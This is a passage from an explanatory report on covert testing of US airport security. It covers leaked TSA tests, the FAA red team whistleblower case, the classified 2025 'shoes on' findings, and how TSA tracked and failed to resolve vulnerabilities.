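In fiscal year 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat the local tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when the contractor tested them, and the results differed from the local ones at most of the airports. According to GAO, TSA concluded that the earlier figures had probably overstated how well screeners did, and that airports were having trouble keeping the tests secret.

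Part of the difficulty, according to officials at 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted, was finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. One of the smaller airports used new hires, members of the National Guard and staff from the FBI and FAA. TSA kept the contractor on for another six months, and the gap between the two sets of results narrowed. Headquarters credited better communication with the airports. The narrower gap made the local figures more believable, but it did not by itself mean that screeners were finding more.

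Security Operations then built the comparison into its new programme. About 80 local teams tested their own airports. Six headquarters teams, with roughly 30 members from airports around the country, travelled to run some of the same scenarios. Under new rules, local organisers had to vary the time and day of the tests and could not recruit testers from the airport being tested. If the local tests were secret and well run, the two groups should have found similar detection rates nationally. TSA set a maximum acceptable difference between the two rates, in percentage points, which it does not disclose to the public.

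GAO checked the results using records of 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. It divided them into three six-month periods and compared only scenarios that both groups of testers had used. For checked baggage, the difference between the groups' detection rates stayed within TSA's limit. For items carried through the checkpoint, whether on the body or in a bag, headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates in all three periods, each time by more than the limit.

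Secrecy may explain why baggage was different. A passenger screener sees the tester, while a screener in the baggage room normally sees only the suitcase.

GAO also found signs that screeners could recognise local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them, which testing staff said was routine. Any screener who recognised the official had good reason to be alert. A screener at another airport told GAO that officers often knew about a test because the organisers used the same bag every time. Screeners passed all three local tests that GAO watched and failed many of the 19 headquarters tests, although three tests are far too few for a useful pass rate.

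Leaks may not account for the whole gap. Local teams received standard kits with some of the materials for a mock bomb, such as the explosive simulant, but had to buy other parts and pack the bags themselves. TSA officials said that differences in construction could make an item easier or harder to find. GAO also counted local results from small airports, which the headquarters teams generally did not visit. If screeners at small airports were better, or had more time for each bag, the comparison would overstate how inflated the local results were. But TSA officials acknowledged the differences in results, and the 2015 contractor had found the same pattern by repeating tests at the same airports.

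Each quarter, TSA's Security Operations reported the less reliable numbers, the local teams' detection rates, to the White House Office of Management and Budget as a measure of how well screeners performed. These figures overstated checkpoint detection, at least compared with the headquarters tests. TSA told the budget office in October 2018 that it was reviewing the quality of the results and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

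If screeners have been tipped off about a test and still miss a mock bomb, they will probably miss it on a normal day too. Finding it mainly shows what they can do when they are paying attention, so the detection rate from a leaked test is best read as a rough ceiling on normal performance. That rate is most useful when compared with the rate from a secret test of the same scenario.

### What it takes to show improvement

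TSA's own review eventually went further than GAO had, finding that neither the headquarters results nor the local ones were reliable for national analysis, according to GAO. In December 2018, TSA stopped using headquarters tests to check local ones. The headquarters rates were still probably closer to the truth than the local ones.

The replacement, called Index Testing, began in March 2020. TSA selected a sample of airports so that it could apply the results nationwide, trained special teams of testers and standardized every test item. A guide specified the items and the procedure, and a separate memorandum covered the day of the week and time of each test. TSA planned to track the detection rate for particular items over time and to study the causes of failures. In April 2020 it began sending the results to airport directors and using them in its internal process for fixing vulnerabilities.

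Each part of the test design rules out one other explanation for a change in the failure rate. The scenarios and test items, including how testers pack the bag, have to stay the same, or a lower failure rate may only mean that the test got easier. The airports have to be a representative sample so that a few good or bad ones don't determine the national result. The tests have to be secret so that checkpoints can't warn each other.

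The rounds also have to be large to detect an improvement. Suppose a fix lowers the true failure rate from 50 to 40 percent, which would be worthwhile. Testers would need about 390 independent tests before the fix and another 390 after it to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. With rounds of 27 tests, the size of GAO's 2024 exercise, they could expect to confirm only a much larger improvement, such as a fall from 50 percent to about 15.

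Screeners can learn fixed scenarios. If the same mock bomb arrives in the same kind of bag every quarter, officers will get better at finding that bomb, and the failure rate will improve more than security does. Inspection's rule excluding officers who had faced the same item before was only a partial remedy, because those officers could still tell colleagues about it. TSA therefore also needs testers who keep inventing new attacks, and it should keep the failures they find out of the trend.

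The timing of the first Index tests also complicates comparison with later ones. Air travel collapsed in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic, and a screener with an almost empty queue can spend longer on each bag, so a later fall in detection might partly reflect passengers returning.

GAO closed its recommendation on the quality of airport tests because TSA had built the new process and collected its first three months of data. GAO did not report that detection had improved, and three months of data could not have shown that it had. TSA classifies trends too, so the public might not know if detection has improved since.

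## Findings kept from the people who could act on them

A covert test can't get a failure fixed if the result never reaches an official who can order the fix. In two American cases, about 25 years apart, insiders said officials had kept bad results from the people who needed them. The first involved the FAA, which oversaw airport security before TSA did. The second began in 2025, after DHS let airline passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints.

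### The FAA's red team

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US airlines were responsible for screening passengers and hired contractors to do it. The FAA wrote the security rules and could fine airlines that broke them. A bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, and two years later the FAA set up a red team to find out how well airport security worked in practice. The team had four to eight members at a time, was based at FAA headquarters, and ran tests at airports in the United States and abroad.

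The FAA's field offices also tested checkpoints, but under standard rules that the airlines' contractors knew. A field tester had to put the mock bomb in an uncluttered bag and position it so that the X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its mock bombs among other things, as a terrorist might.

Bogdan Dzakovic, whose account of advance warnings appears earlier, joined the red team in 1995. About a month after the attacks, he filed a disclosure with the Office of Special Counsel, which receives whistleblower reports from federal employees. He alleged that FAA managers had suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines. He said they had told testers to leave some findings out of their reports and not to return to airports that had done especially badly.

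In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, Dzakovic (2003) told the 9/11 Commission that the red team had got past security up to 90 percent of the time. He also said that its 1998 checkpoint results were roughly the reverse of the field offices', so where a field office reported that screeners found 90 percent of the test items, the red team would report about 10 percent. Differences in how the two groups packed the items could account for much of that gap, so the gap doesn't prove that the field offices falsified anything.

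The law required the Office of Special Counsel to send a disclosure like this to the department concerned, which then had to investigate itself. The FAA was part of the Department of Transportation, and the secretary assigned the investigation to the department's inspector general, Kenneth Mead. Dzakovic had little faith in that office. He said he had gone to it before the attacks, and a senior official had told him it could not act against the FAA for political reasons.

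### What the investigators confirmed

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) found no evidence that managers had deliberately suppressed results. The red team had sent headquarters a written report after every trip. The two managers whom Dzakovic accused, Admiral Cathal Flynn and Leo Boivin, denied the allegations. The team's job generally did not include retesting, although the team did go back to some airports.

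One of those airports was San Juan, Puerto Rico, where Dzakovic said Boivin had stopped a test and silenced him. In April 1998 a red team member booked a flight from Miami to Barbados, got off at the stop in San Juan and did not reboard. The airline should have noticed and taken her checked bag off the plane. Dzakovic said the airline's manager told her they couldn't do security when the airport was that busy, and that Boivin ordered him to leave the remark out of his report.

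The tester did not recall the remark. Boivin did not remember the trip but said he would never have given such an order. The written report doesn't contain the remark, which fits both versions. The report's existence contradicts Dzakovic's original allegation that Boivin had told him not to write one. A local FAA office also followed up and found that the bag had never left Miami. It still sent the airline a letter of correction because the airline's staff had not followed the manual procedure for matching passengers to bags.

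Dzakovic had a stronger example from Frankfurt, where the red team planned 60 tests of the X-ray screening of checked bags in 1996. Screeners missed the mock bomb in the first 13 suitcases. The FAA paused the tests so that the airlines could improve, but when it resumed them a few months later, the screeners missed another 18. Flynn then ended the project. Dzakovic said that the FAA did nothing about the problem and never sent the team back.

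The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) put this objection to the investigators, who replied that the FAA had acted. Its inspectors had trained the screeners with X-ray pictures of the bags they had missed, and its regional manager had persuaded the German government to add more layers of screening. FAA headquarters had expected the screeners to fail because the X-ray images were poor, and it wanted figures that would persuade Congress to pay for better machines. This account comes largely from the officials involved, and no published retest shows that the training worked. But it undercuts the claim that the FAA ignored the result, although nobody had told the testers what the FAA had done or why it wanted the figures.

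The investigators confirmed that Boivin had ordered testers to contact local FAA security managers before they tested CTX bomb-detection machines. He said he wanted to avoid wasted trips to airports where the machine was broken or had no trained operator, and the investigators had often run into broken machines themselves. They found that the failure rate was slightly higher after the order. This is evidence against Dzakovic's account of the effect of warnings, but it isn't decisive because the testers did not follow the order consistently.

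The faults that the investigators did confirm occurred after the red team had filed its reports. Headquarters sent summaries to the field offices, which supervised the airlines day to day. It also wrote to the airlines to demand corrections, but the field offices usually did not get those letters or the airlines' replies. A field inspector could therefore know that a local checkpoint had failed without knowing what the airline had promised to do about it. Headquarters also did not track whether anyone had fixed the weaknesses.

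The legal position made this worse. The FAA told the investigators that it could not use red team findings to bring enforcement cases, because the team's methods went beyond the standard tests that the contractors knew about. An airline was in more legal danger from failing an easy test than from failing a realistic one. (The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also listed fines among the FAA's responses to red team findings, and did not explain how the two fit together.)

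After the attacks, the inspector general's office took over covert testing for a time and found that many of the weaknesses the red team had reported were still there.

Elaine Kaplan, who headed the Office of Special Counsel, sent her conclusions to the president on 18 March 2003. She accepted the investigators' findings as reasonable, including the finding on deliberate suppression, but used harsher terms than their "programmatic weaknesses". She wrote that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and created a substantial and specific danger to public safety. She added that the result was the same whether the FAA had hidden the findings or neglected them.

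That is true for passengers, but the two problems need different remedies. If managers hide findings, somebody has to remove or discipline them. If reports get lost between offices, the agency needs a rule about who receives them and a way to track what happens next. Admiral James Loy, then the head of the new TSA, reported that its covert testing office had set up a system to track its recommendations. He also said that no former red team member would work there, and that this would remove any concern about continued mismanagement. Kaplan objected that the investigators had blamed senior managers, not the testers, and that Loy hadn't said what had happened to those managers.

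### The tests after the shoe rule ended

Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, announced on 8 July 2025 that passengers could keep their shoes on. WTOP reported that DHS said the change would shorten waiting times, and that new technology and other layers of security would maintain standards. A source briefed on the decision told CBS News that DHS had not directly consulted TSA before the announcement.

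Testers working for Joseph Cuffari, the DHS inspector general, then tried to get prohibited items through the checkpoints. They found that some of TSA's full-body scanners could not scan shoes, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in *TSA’s “Shoes On” Policy May Have Created A Security Gap, Report Says*, a post on the travel blog Your Mileage May Vary. The Daily Beast, which also relied on the Journal, wrote in *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder* that "most" of the scanners had this problem. "Some" is safer because it is the Journal's own word and the report itself is classified.

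On 26 August 2025, seven weeks after Noem changed the rule, Cuffari sent her a "Seven-Day Letter" without waiting for the final report. This is a rare kind of warning that inspectors general use for especially serious problems. He told her in it that the finding needed swift corrective action. The date comes from a letter by Senator Tammy Duckworth, published in full in her office's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*.

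DHS then classified a key result of the tests as Top Secret, and a memorandum from Noem dated 18 September limited who could see it. According to Cuffari's letters, which CBS News obtained, Noem designated 13 people: three members of Congress, two employees of Cuffari's office, seven DHS employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. Anyone else needed her written permission. TSA's leaders were not among the 13, although TSA would have to carry out most repairs.

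Cuffari wrote that his office had been unable to discuss the substance of the audit with TSA since that date. He asked Noem to withdraw the restriction, but she did not. DHS sent no technical comments, which agencies use to point out factual mistakes in a draft report. He issued the final report on 1 November, and DHS missed the 30 January 2026 deadline for sending its management decision.

It is less clear what TSA's leadership knew. Duckworth wrote that Ha Nguyen McNeill, TSA's acting head, had testified under oath that she read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings and recommendations. If so, McNeill knew at least some of the findings from then on, despite the restriction. She may have read a version without the Top Secret finding, but no public document shows whether she did. Duckworth did not say when McNeill testified. McNeill was a witness at a House hearing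 on 25 March 2026, according to AAAE's *Hearing Report* (2026), but that account does not show that she discussed the tests there.

McNeill's testimony makes TSA's leadership look more responsible for the missing reply. The restriction could explain why TSA did not work with the auditors in the autumn, but it is a weaker excuse for an acting administrator who had read the report, agreed with it and still sent nothing by the end of January. Even if she lacked permission to reply about the restricted finding, that would not obviously have stopped her from responding to the rest of the report.

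### Two accounts of the repair

Cuffari challenged Noem's sworn claim that the department had already implemented all of the report's recommendations. On 4 March 2026 he wrote to McNeill that he had asked both DHS and TSA for information about this, but neither had given his office any, in writing or orally. He requested the original documents describing each action and any supporting evidence.

Noem's statement could still be true despite the memo, because TSA could have changed a procedure without telling the auditors. But implementing every recommendation should have produced orders, training records or purchase documents, and DHS could have settled the matter by handing them over.

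Cuffari was a party to this dispute. Before it started, Democrats had questioned his independence at a House hearing in July 2025, and Republicans had accused them of a smear campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Embattled Homeland Security Watchdog Pressed on Independence* (2025). Eight months later, Democrats were relying on his letters. His main claims do not require much trust in him, however, because they concern dates and missing documents that DHS could easily have produced.

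A DHS spokesperson denied that Noem had ignored the findings, according to The Daily Beast. In another statement, to CBS News, DHS said it was confident in its layers of security and that TSA had run more than 1,000 red team tests within the past year. DHS didn't give the results of those tests, and their number doesn't show whether the scanners can now find a bomb in a shoe.

Congress had trouble getting the findings. At a Senate hearing in early March, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley said that GAO had been unable to obtain the report or speak to TSA staff for its own review. DHS lawyers, not the inspector general's staff, had briefed members of Congress. Former officials who had overseen earlier covert tests told CBS News that this was a significant departure from normal practice.

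The law allows a secretary to restrict an inspector general's work on national security grounds. Cuffari described the procedure in a letter to Congress dated 2 March, which Senator Gary Peters (2026) attached to his own letter. The secretary may deny access to records or end an audit, but must give the inspector general written reasons. The inspector general must then inform the president and Congress and say whether he agrees. Cuffari wrote that no secretary had ever sent him such a notice.

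His letter was about blocked databases and other investigations, and did not mention the shoe tests. Noem's memorandum also worked differently, since it let the audit finish and limited who could hear about one result. Still, Congress had thought about secrets too sensitive for normal oversight, and its procedure required the secretary to put her reasons in writing for the president and Congress to examine.

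President Trump announced Noem's dismissal on 5 March. In her 3 April letter to McNeill, Duckworth demanded that TSA bring back the old shoe rule until the agency had made comprehensive repairs and the inspector general had tested them. This would have required a retest, which is optional under the normal process. Duckworth also wrote that TSA had still not sent its management decision.

Neither Noem nor McNeill is still in charge. Markwayne Mullin replaced Noem in late March, and David Cummins became TSA's administrator on 7 August 2026, according to the Transportation Security Administration's *David Cummins confirmed as new TSA Administrator* (2026). CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* reported that passengers could still keep their shoes on in September. Cummins told the reporters TSA was doing a "much better job" of detecting threats. He gave no figures, and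 the story did not mention a management decision. The last public confirmation that the decision was missing is therefore from April, and TSA may have sent one since.

The ordinary audit process does work between TSA and the DHS inspector general. Later in 2026, TSA agreed to all five recommendations in an audit of its computer accounts and gave a date for finishing the related policy changes (ExecutiveGov, *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit*, 2026). That audit was unclassified and did not embarrass the department's leaders.

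### Where each finding stopped

The two cases differ at almost every step between the test and the repair.

| Step | FAA red team | Shoes-on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Testers wrote one after every trip | Urgent letter in August 2025, final report in November |
| Recipient | Headquarters had the reports, field offices had summaries | The secretary had the letter, and 13 people could see the key finding |
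| Response | Headquarters wrote to airlines but rarely told field offices | Management decision due 30 January 2026, still missing on 3 April |
| Repair | Some training, letters and fines, but no sustained improvement | Noem said it was complete, Cuffari had seen no evidence |
| Retest | Occasional, and seldom meant to check a repair | No public result |
| Concealment | Investigators found no evidence that it was deliberate | The restriction was deliberate, the reason for it is disputed |

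FAA headquarters had the information but failed to get it to the people who supervised the airlines, which could happen without any one person deciding to hide it. In 2025, by contrast, the secretary decided who could see the findings. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that her office had raised the classification to keep the findings from becoming public. Their claim about motive is anonymous, and a wish to protect passengers from attackers would have led to the same memorandum.

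Noem also had more power to act than anyone the memorandum excluded. She had ended the shoe rule and could have restored it without explaining the test result to screeners. Secrecy therefore cannot explain why she did not restore it. She may have thought the risk was acceptable or that other measures had dealt with it.

One can reasonably argue for accepting the risk. View from the Wing, a travel blog that supported the change, points out that a man tried to blow up a plane with explosives in his underwear in 2009, and that the government never made passengers take off their underwear for separate screening. On this view, a scanner's blind spot does not automatically justify delaying every traveller. But the management decision exists so that an agency can make this kind of argument. DHS could have disagreed with the recommendations and given its reasons, and the auditors could then have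 responded. Instead, Noem said that the department had implemented all of them.

### Secrecy towards the public and towards TSA

The best reason for secrecy is that publishing a weakness helps attackers. The danger is greatest when the weakness is specific, easy to exploit and slow to fix. If a scanner cannot screen inside shoes, for example, anyone who reads about it knows where to hide an explosive, while TSA would need time to modify or replace its machines. AI developers face a similar choice over whether to publish a working attack.

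This is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from TSA, which can't fix a scanner without knowing what it misses. The government has made this distinction before. After the 2017 checkpoint tests, the results stayed classified, but the inspector general sent TSA eight recommendations, as Good Morning America reported. TSA publicly agreed with the findings and said it was making changes, according to International Airport Review. After separate covert tests of checked baggage, the inspector general published an unclassified summary while the details stayed secret, and TSA accepted all three recommendations, HSToday reported.

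Adding the head of TSA and a few specialists to the 2025 list of 13 people allowed to see the result would have made a leak only slightly more likely. TSA has about 60,000 employees, but few of them would need the result. Engineers would need to know which scanners had failed and how, while screeners would need only the new procedure. The central finding leaked despite the short list. The Journal had reported it by February 2026, so an attacker could read about the blind spot while the auditors were still waiting for a repair plan. Details that would make an attack easier, such as the scanner models and the items that got through, may still be secret and worth protecting.

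Keeping findings secret from the public also removes outside pressure to fix the failures. Dzakovic argued that FAA managers had gambled that nothing would happen if they kept the weaknesses secret and left the airlines undisturbed. The investigation did not establish that motive. His account also suggests that informing the right people privately is not enough. He said that before the attacks he had taken his evidence to GAO, which had no power to act, and to members of Congress responsible for the FAA, who did nothing.

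A confidential warning about the 2015 test results was enough to get Jeh Johnson, then homeland security secretary, to give orders before the failure rate leaked. The tests are still the usual example of publicity getting results, and Good Morning America wrote that the leaked failure rate led to major changes at TSA. The leak may have helped to keep the pressure on afterwards.

The confidential warning had no visible effect in 2025. Even Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, relied on the Journal to describe what the scanners had missed. Congress cannot press for a fix to a failure it doesn't know about. The inspector general could have informed more members in a secure briefing without disclosing the findings to the public.

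If official channels fail, an employee may still blow the whistle. Much of TSA's information is unclassified but labeled "sensitive security information". In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that no law specifically prohibits whistleblowers from disclosing information with this label, as the advocacy group Empower Oversight (2024) explained in a letter to the inspector general. The group also repeated a complaint that TSA had misused the label. Legal protection may not save a whistleblower's career. Dzakovic said TSA had him punching holes in paper for new employees' binders, while Loy maintained that Dzakovic had meaningful work. In March 2003 the Office of Special Counsel was still investigating Dzakovic's complaint of retaliation.

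The ruling concerned unclassified information, so that protection would not cover an employee who told a newspaper about the shoe finding after DHS had classified it Top Secret.

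## Findings without an owner or a deadline

Findings can go unresolved even when nobody tries to hide them. Between 2015 and 2018, TSA's Inspection office sent nine findings from its covert tests to a process that TSA had created to fix such weaknesses. By September 2018, the process had not resolved any of them.

### The same problem in 2008

GAO had described the underlying problem ten years earlier. From March 2003 to June 2007, Inspection used its covert tests to make 43 recommendations, such as extra training for screeners and clearer procedures. TSA had implemented 25 of them by August 2008, according to Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008).

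TSA's leaders were regularly briefed on the test results and received the testers' reports, including their recommendations. But according to GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008), TSA had no systematic way to make sure that anyone considered each recommendation, or to record why it did or didn't act. The other 18 recommendations may have been too expensive, badly conceived or still in progress. Without written reasons, neither an outsider nor a new manager could tell whether TSA had considered and rejected a recommendation or neglected it.

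GAO made five recommendations. It wanted Security Operations to promptly consider everything the testers proposed and to record why it did or did not act. It also wanted that office to check whether each fix had worked, for example with a follow-up covert test. In its public reply, TSA agreed to a formal process for communication between Security Operations and the testers' office.

In 2015 TSA reviewed how it handled known weaknesses and reached a conclusion much like GAO's. Its procedures were scattered across the agency, and nobody had enough oversight of a weakness to make sure it was fixed. Inspection's staff did not know about all the expertise elsewhere in TSA that could help fix weaknesses. TSA responded by creating the Security Vulnerability Management Process.

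### How the process worked

The process covered weaknesses in any part of TSA's work, whether found through a covert test, a routine inspection, an internal audit or an investigation of employee misconduct. GAO described how the process handled findings in 2018.

Inspection decided which of its test findings counted as security vulnerabilities and submitted those to the Strategy, Policy Coordination, and Innovation office, which was under the TSA administrator's chief of staff. That office sent each vulnerability to one of two review groups. The Executive Risk Steering Committee, made up of the assistant administrators who led TSA's program offices, received those that involved a terrorist threat to the whole transportation sector or could keep TSA from achieving its mission. The Risk Assessment Integrated Project Team, which had members from each program office, received the rest.

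The review group worked out which parts of TSA the weakness affected and whether they could repair it. One office then became the vulnerability owner. It had to study the weakness, look for links to weaknesses TSA already knew about, write a repair plan, carry it out once approved, and keep TSA's leaders informed. Inspection could help with temporary measures but was not responsible for the repair, so the testers depended on other offices to fix what they found.

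Before closing a finding, the review group assessed whether the risk was within what TSA was willing to accept. Officials told GAO that the agency was averse to any weakness that could have catastrophic consequences, such as the loss of an airplane. TSA needs some rule of this kind, because no checkpoint can stop everything and money spent on a minor gap isn't available for a worse one. But under this rule, "closed" can mean either that the repair removed the weakness or that some of it remains at a level TSA considers tolerable. Since a retest was optional and came after closure, the group could make this judgement without new evidence from a checkpoint.

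The strategy office was supposed to enforce deadlines for repairs, but GAO found that it set no timeframes or milestones. The charter for the process did not explain how the office should monitor progress or who should escalate a stalled case.

### Nine findings in September 2018

GAO looked at everything that Inspection had submitted since the process began.

| Number of findings | Position in September 2018 | Time in the process |
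|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed, because the relevant office had changed its policies | 2 years |
| 5 | Had owners, and repair work was under way on three | 9, 9, 18, 26 and 30 months |
| 3 | Had no owner when GAO reviewed them | 4, 5 and 7 months |

GAO wrote in its summary that the process had resolved none of the nine findings, but in the main text it treated the closed finding as an exception. Charles Johnson, who led GAO's homeland security work, later told Congress that this finding had been closed outside the process. The policy changes addressed Inspection's interim findings, so somebody did act on the testers' work, even if the new process did not prompt them to.

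Only three of the nine findings directly concerned the screening of passengers or checked baggage. The audit is therefore better evidence of how TSA handled weaknesses in general than of how many remained at the checkpoint.

TSA had implemented 25 out of 43 recommendations by 2008, but that count and the zero out of nine measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the formal process made matters worse. A recommendation to retrain screeners can be a small job, while the 2015 process was meant for systemic weaknesses that several offices might have to fix together. GAO's 2008 figure also did not show that the 25 measures had worked.

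Having an owner did not guarantee progress either. Two of the five findings with owners had no repair work under way. For two of the five, TSA had not consistently recorded when it assigned the owner, so GAO could not work out how long the assignment had taken. An agency that doesn't record these dates cannot tell which of its offices is causing the delay.

TSA told GAO that it had assigned owners to the three remaining findings in September 2018, during the audit. The timing suggests that GAO's attention helped, although TSA may have been about to assign owners anyway.

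A weakness in the testing itself also persisted after it was reported. In July 2017, DHS's Science and Technology Directorate finished evaluating the tool that Security Operations' testers used to record why a screener had failed. It found that testers were unsure what the three available causes meant, and recommended better guidance. GAO later watched headquarters testers choose one cause by default once they had ruled out the other two.

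Security Operations agreed with the recommendation and began to write the guidance. In September 2018 its managers said they had suspended the work because TSA was moving the testing programme to Inspection. Inspection's officials were unsure what they would change. Both offices knew about the problem, but apparently neither was fixing it. TSA gave GAO revised guidance in May 2020, almost three years after the evaluation.

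### TSA's explanations

TSA officials told GAO that some fixes took longer because they involved many offices, and that complex threats could require new technology. They also blamed changes in leadership and staff. The fix for one finding had been delayed for more than two years, partly because TSA's leadership changed in 2016. Staff changes in the office responsible for another finding had delayed its fix for just as long. By September 2018, TSA said the first fix was almost complete, and the office responsible for the second was preparing a proposal.

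These are good reasons for a slow repair, especially if TSA has to develop or buy a machine. They don't explain why it took seven months to choose an office to take charge, which requires no new technology. Staff turnover is also a reason to have deadlines, because a new manager who inherits a plan with dates can see what is late. GAO pointed out that TSA could set longer deadlines for complicated repairs and adjust them if problems arose. TSA's officials agreed that the process lacked clear deadlines and a way to monitor whether offices met them.

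TSA had also taken some temporary measures while formal repairs were pending. After one finding showed that its explosives specialists had used screening equipment incorrectly when clearing passengers through the checkpoint, Inspection worked with Security Operations to send interim guidance to the airports. GAO did not report a test of whether the specialists then used the equipment correctly, and it considered a formal repair important because some of the findings affected commercial aviation as a whole.

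Some repairs didn't need the process. After an analysis of covert test results in early 2016, Security Operations changed how screeners X-ray carry-on bags. It could probably move faster because the same office had spotted the problem and ran the procedure.

### What GAO accepted as proof

GAO made nine recommendations in 2019 and has since marked all of them "Closed – Implemented". (The number is a coincidence. GAO's recommendations concerned how TSA ran its tests and handled the results, and were separate from Inspection's nine findings.)

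Two of the recommendations dealt directly with the stalled process. In June 2019 TSA sent GAO a revised charter that gave the executive committee 60 days after receiving a finding to name an owner and set a plan of action. The three findings without owners in 2018 had each already waited about twice that long or more. Under further changes that TSA approved in September, a senior executive would sponsor each finding, and TSA would review the finding's status every quarter. If an office missed a milestone, the case would go to a group of TSA leaders that included the administrator and deputy administrator.

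GAO closed both recommendations on the basis of these changes to the charter, because TSA had set timeframes and a procedure for monitoring them, as GAO had asked. GAO concluded only that TSA was "better positioned" to make progress.

The revised charter shows what TSA's staff were supposed to do. To check whether they did it, an auditor would need to know when each later finding arrived and when it got an owner. GAO's explanation for closing the recommendations doesn't include those dates or mention what happened to the eight findings open in 2018. It also gives no evidence about detection.

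The committee could therefore meet every deadline in the charter without making screeners any more likely to find a bomb. A repair might also have raised detection a great deal, but a reader couldn't tell from the reasons GAO gave for closure.

GAO accepted similar evidence for a recommendation about sharing good practices among airports. TSA officials visited 20 of the largest airports in 2019, and in February 2020 they launched an internal website for useful covert testing methods. The site listed about 12 methods by March. GAO did not report whether other airports had adopted any of them.

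GAO has practical reasons to close recommendations this way. An agency controls its procedures much more directly than its detection rate, which can also change with the threat, the equipment and the number of passengers. If GAO waited for proof of better detection, it might keep a recommendation open for years after TSA had done everything GAO asked. Closing a recommendation therefore means that TSA has done what GAO asked, but does not establish that the airport is safer. TSA's Index Testing of detection rates could supply some of that evidence, but its results are classified.

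### The 2019 hearing

The House Committee on Oversight and Reform questioned TSA, GAO and the inspector general's office on 25 June 2019, shortly after TSA revised the charter. Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for Washington, D.C., asked Johnson whether GAO had seen the result of the new timelines. He replied that GAO would have to go back and look, according to the committee's printed record, *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (2019).

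David Pekoske, then TSA's administrator, promised to hold quarterly meetings on risk himself. He also said that TSA would do more repeatable covert tests to see whether changes had the intended effect. As an example, he said that TSA had covertly tested its canine teams, made adjustments and was about to test them again. He did not give the results.

Much of the plan depended on Pekoske's attention, but since April he had also been doing the job of deputy secretary of homeland security, while an acting deputy ran TSA day to day. Pekoske said he had a strong team and intended to serve his full five-year term. TSA had blamed earlier delays on changes of leadership, so a written rule for escalating stalled cases was a useful safeguard for the next change.

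Some of the testimony shows how easily the terms "resolved" and "closed" can confuse people. Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, asked about the nine vulnerabilities and whether "nothing is done" was different from "formally resolved". Pekoske answered with a count of recommendations, saying that TSA had taken some action on every one and that the vast majority were "resolved, but not closed". Recommendations come from auditors, so Higgins still did not learn how many of the testers' findings TSA had fixed. A recommendation can also be "resolved" before TSA has carried out the agreed plan.

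Donald Bumgardner, speaking for the inspector general's office, said it had made 136 security recommendations to TSA in 24 reports since 2014, and that 39 were still open. Seventeen of those dated from fiscal year 2017 or earlier. He gave some of the same reasons as TSA, including slow technology and changes in leadership, but added that TSA often did not send enough evidence when his office asked for changes that produced results. Some recommendations may therefore stay open because the auditors want stronger proof, so the number still open is a poor measure of how much TSA has fixed.

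When John Sarbanes, a Democrat from Maryland, asked the auditors to grade TSA's response, Johnson said that DHS as a whole had closed about 76 percent of GAO's recommendations within four years and that TSA had closed nearly half of about 85. Bumgardner hesitated to give a grade, but said that it would not have been very high before 2015 and that TSA had paid more attention since. Neither gave a detection rate, which would have been classified.

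Republican members spent much of the hearing discussing the southern border, where TSA had 349 volunteers that day. The committee's chairman, Elijah Cummings, argued that sending them there weakened aviation security, and Pekoske denied it.

### A bill that required a retest

On the day of the hearing, Cummings introduced a bill with Bennie Thompson, the chairman of the House homeland security committee. The *Covert Testing and Risk Mitigation Improvement Act of 2019* (2019), printed in full in the Congressional Record, would have put deadlines for handling test findings into law. It went further than TSA's revised charter in one important respect.

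| Step | TSA's process in 2018 | Revised charter, 2019 | House bill, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an owner | No deadline | 60 days after submission | Not mentioned |
| Find the root cause | No deadline | Not mentioned by GAO | 60 days after the weakness is identified |
| Decide on a repair | No deadline | Plan of action within the same 60 days | 120 days after the weakness is identified |
| Monitor progress | No set method | Quarterly review by TSA, with missed milestones sent to its leaders | Status report to two committees of Congress with each annual budget request |
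| Retest | In some cases, after closure | Not mentioned by GAO | Within 180 days of completing the repair |

GAO had suggested follow-up tests in 2008, and the bill would have required them. TSA would have had to include the results in its status reports to Congress, so the committees could have seen both whether TSA had completed a repair and whether the repair worked. The details could have stayed in a classified annex.

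The bill would have let TSA leave a weakness unfixed if it recorded its reasons, which is close to what GAO had asked for in 2008. Those records would have made it easier to tell an accepted risk from a forgotten one.

However, a single test soon after a repair would have satisfied the retest requirement, so a repair that later became less effective could have gone unnoticed. The bill also called for a separate long-term programme that would use fixed scenarios to measure changes in overall screening, which might have detected some of these declines.

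Cummings died in October 2019. The House passed his bill on 9 December under a shortened procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The two members who spoke, a Democrat and a Republican, supported it. The vote did not bind TSA, because the Senate also had to pass the bill. The House record does not cover what the Senate did next. GAO's explanations for closing its recommendations, which run to August 2020, are based on TSA's own documents and do not mention a new law. These sources therefore give no basis for treating the bill's deadlines, including the one for a retest, as legal requirements.

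## Why repairs often fail to raise detection

An agency can assign a finding to someone, set a deadline and complete the repair, yet screeners may still miss as many weapons as before. Sometimes the repair addresses the wrong cause. Testers often record only that a person failed, which makes retraining seem the obvious answer, but experiments suggest that ordinary training does little about one common reason people overlook weapons.

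### Blaming the screener

After the inspector general's 2015 tests, TSA's Security Operations wanted to know why its screeners failed as well as how often. In April 2016 it gave its testers a web tool for attributing each failure to the screener's knowledge, skill or "value", meaning how important the screener considered the procedure.

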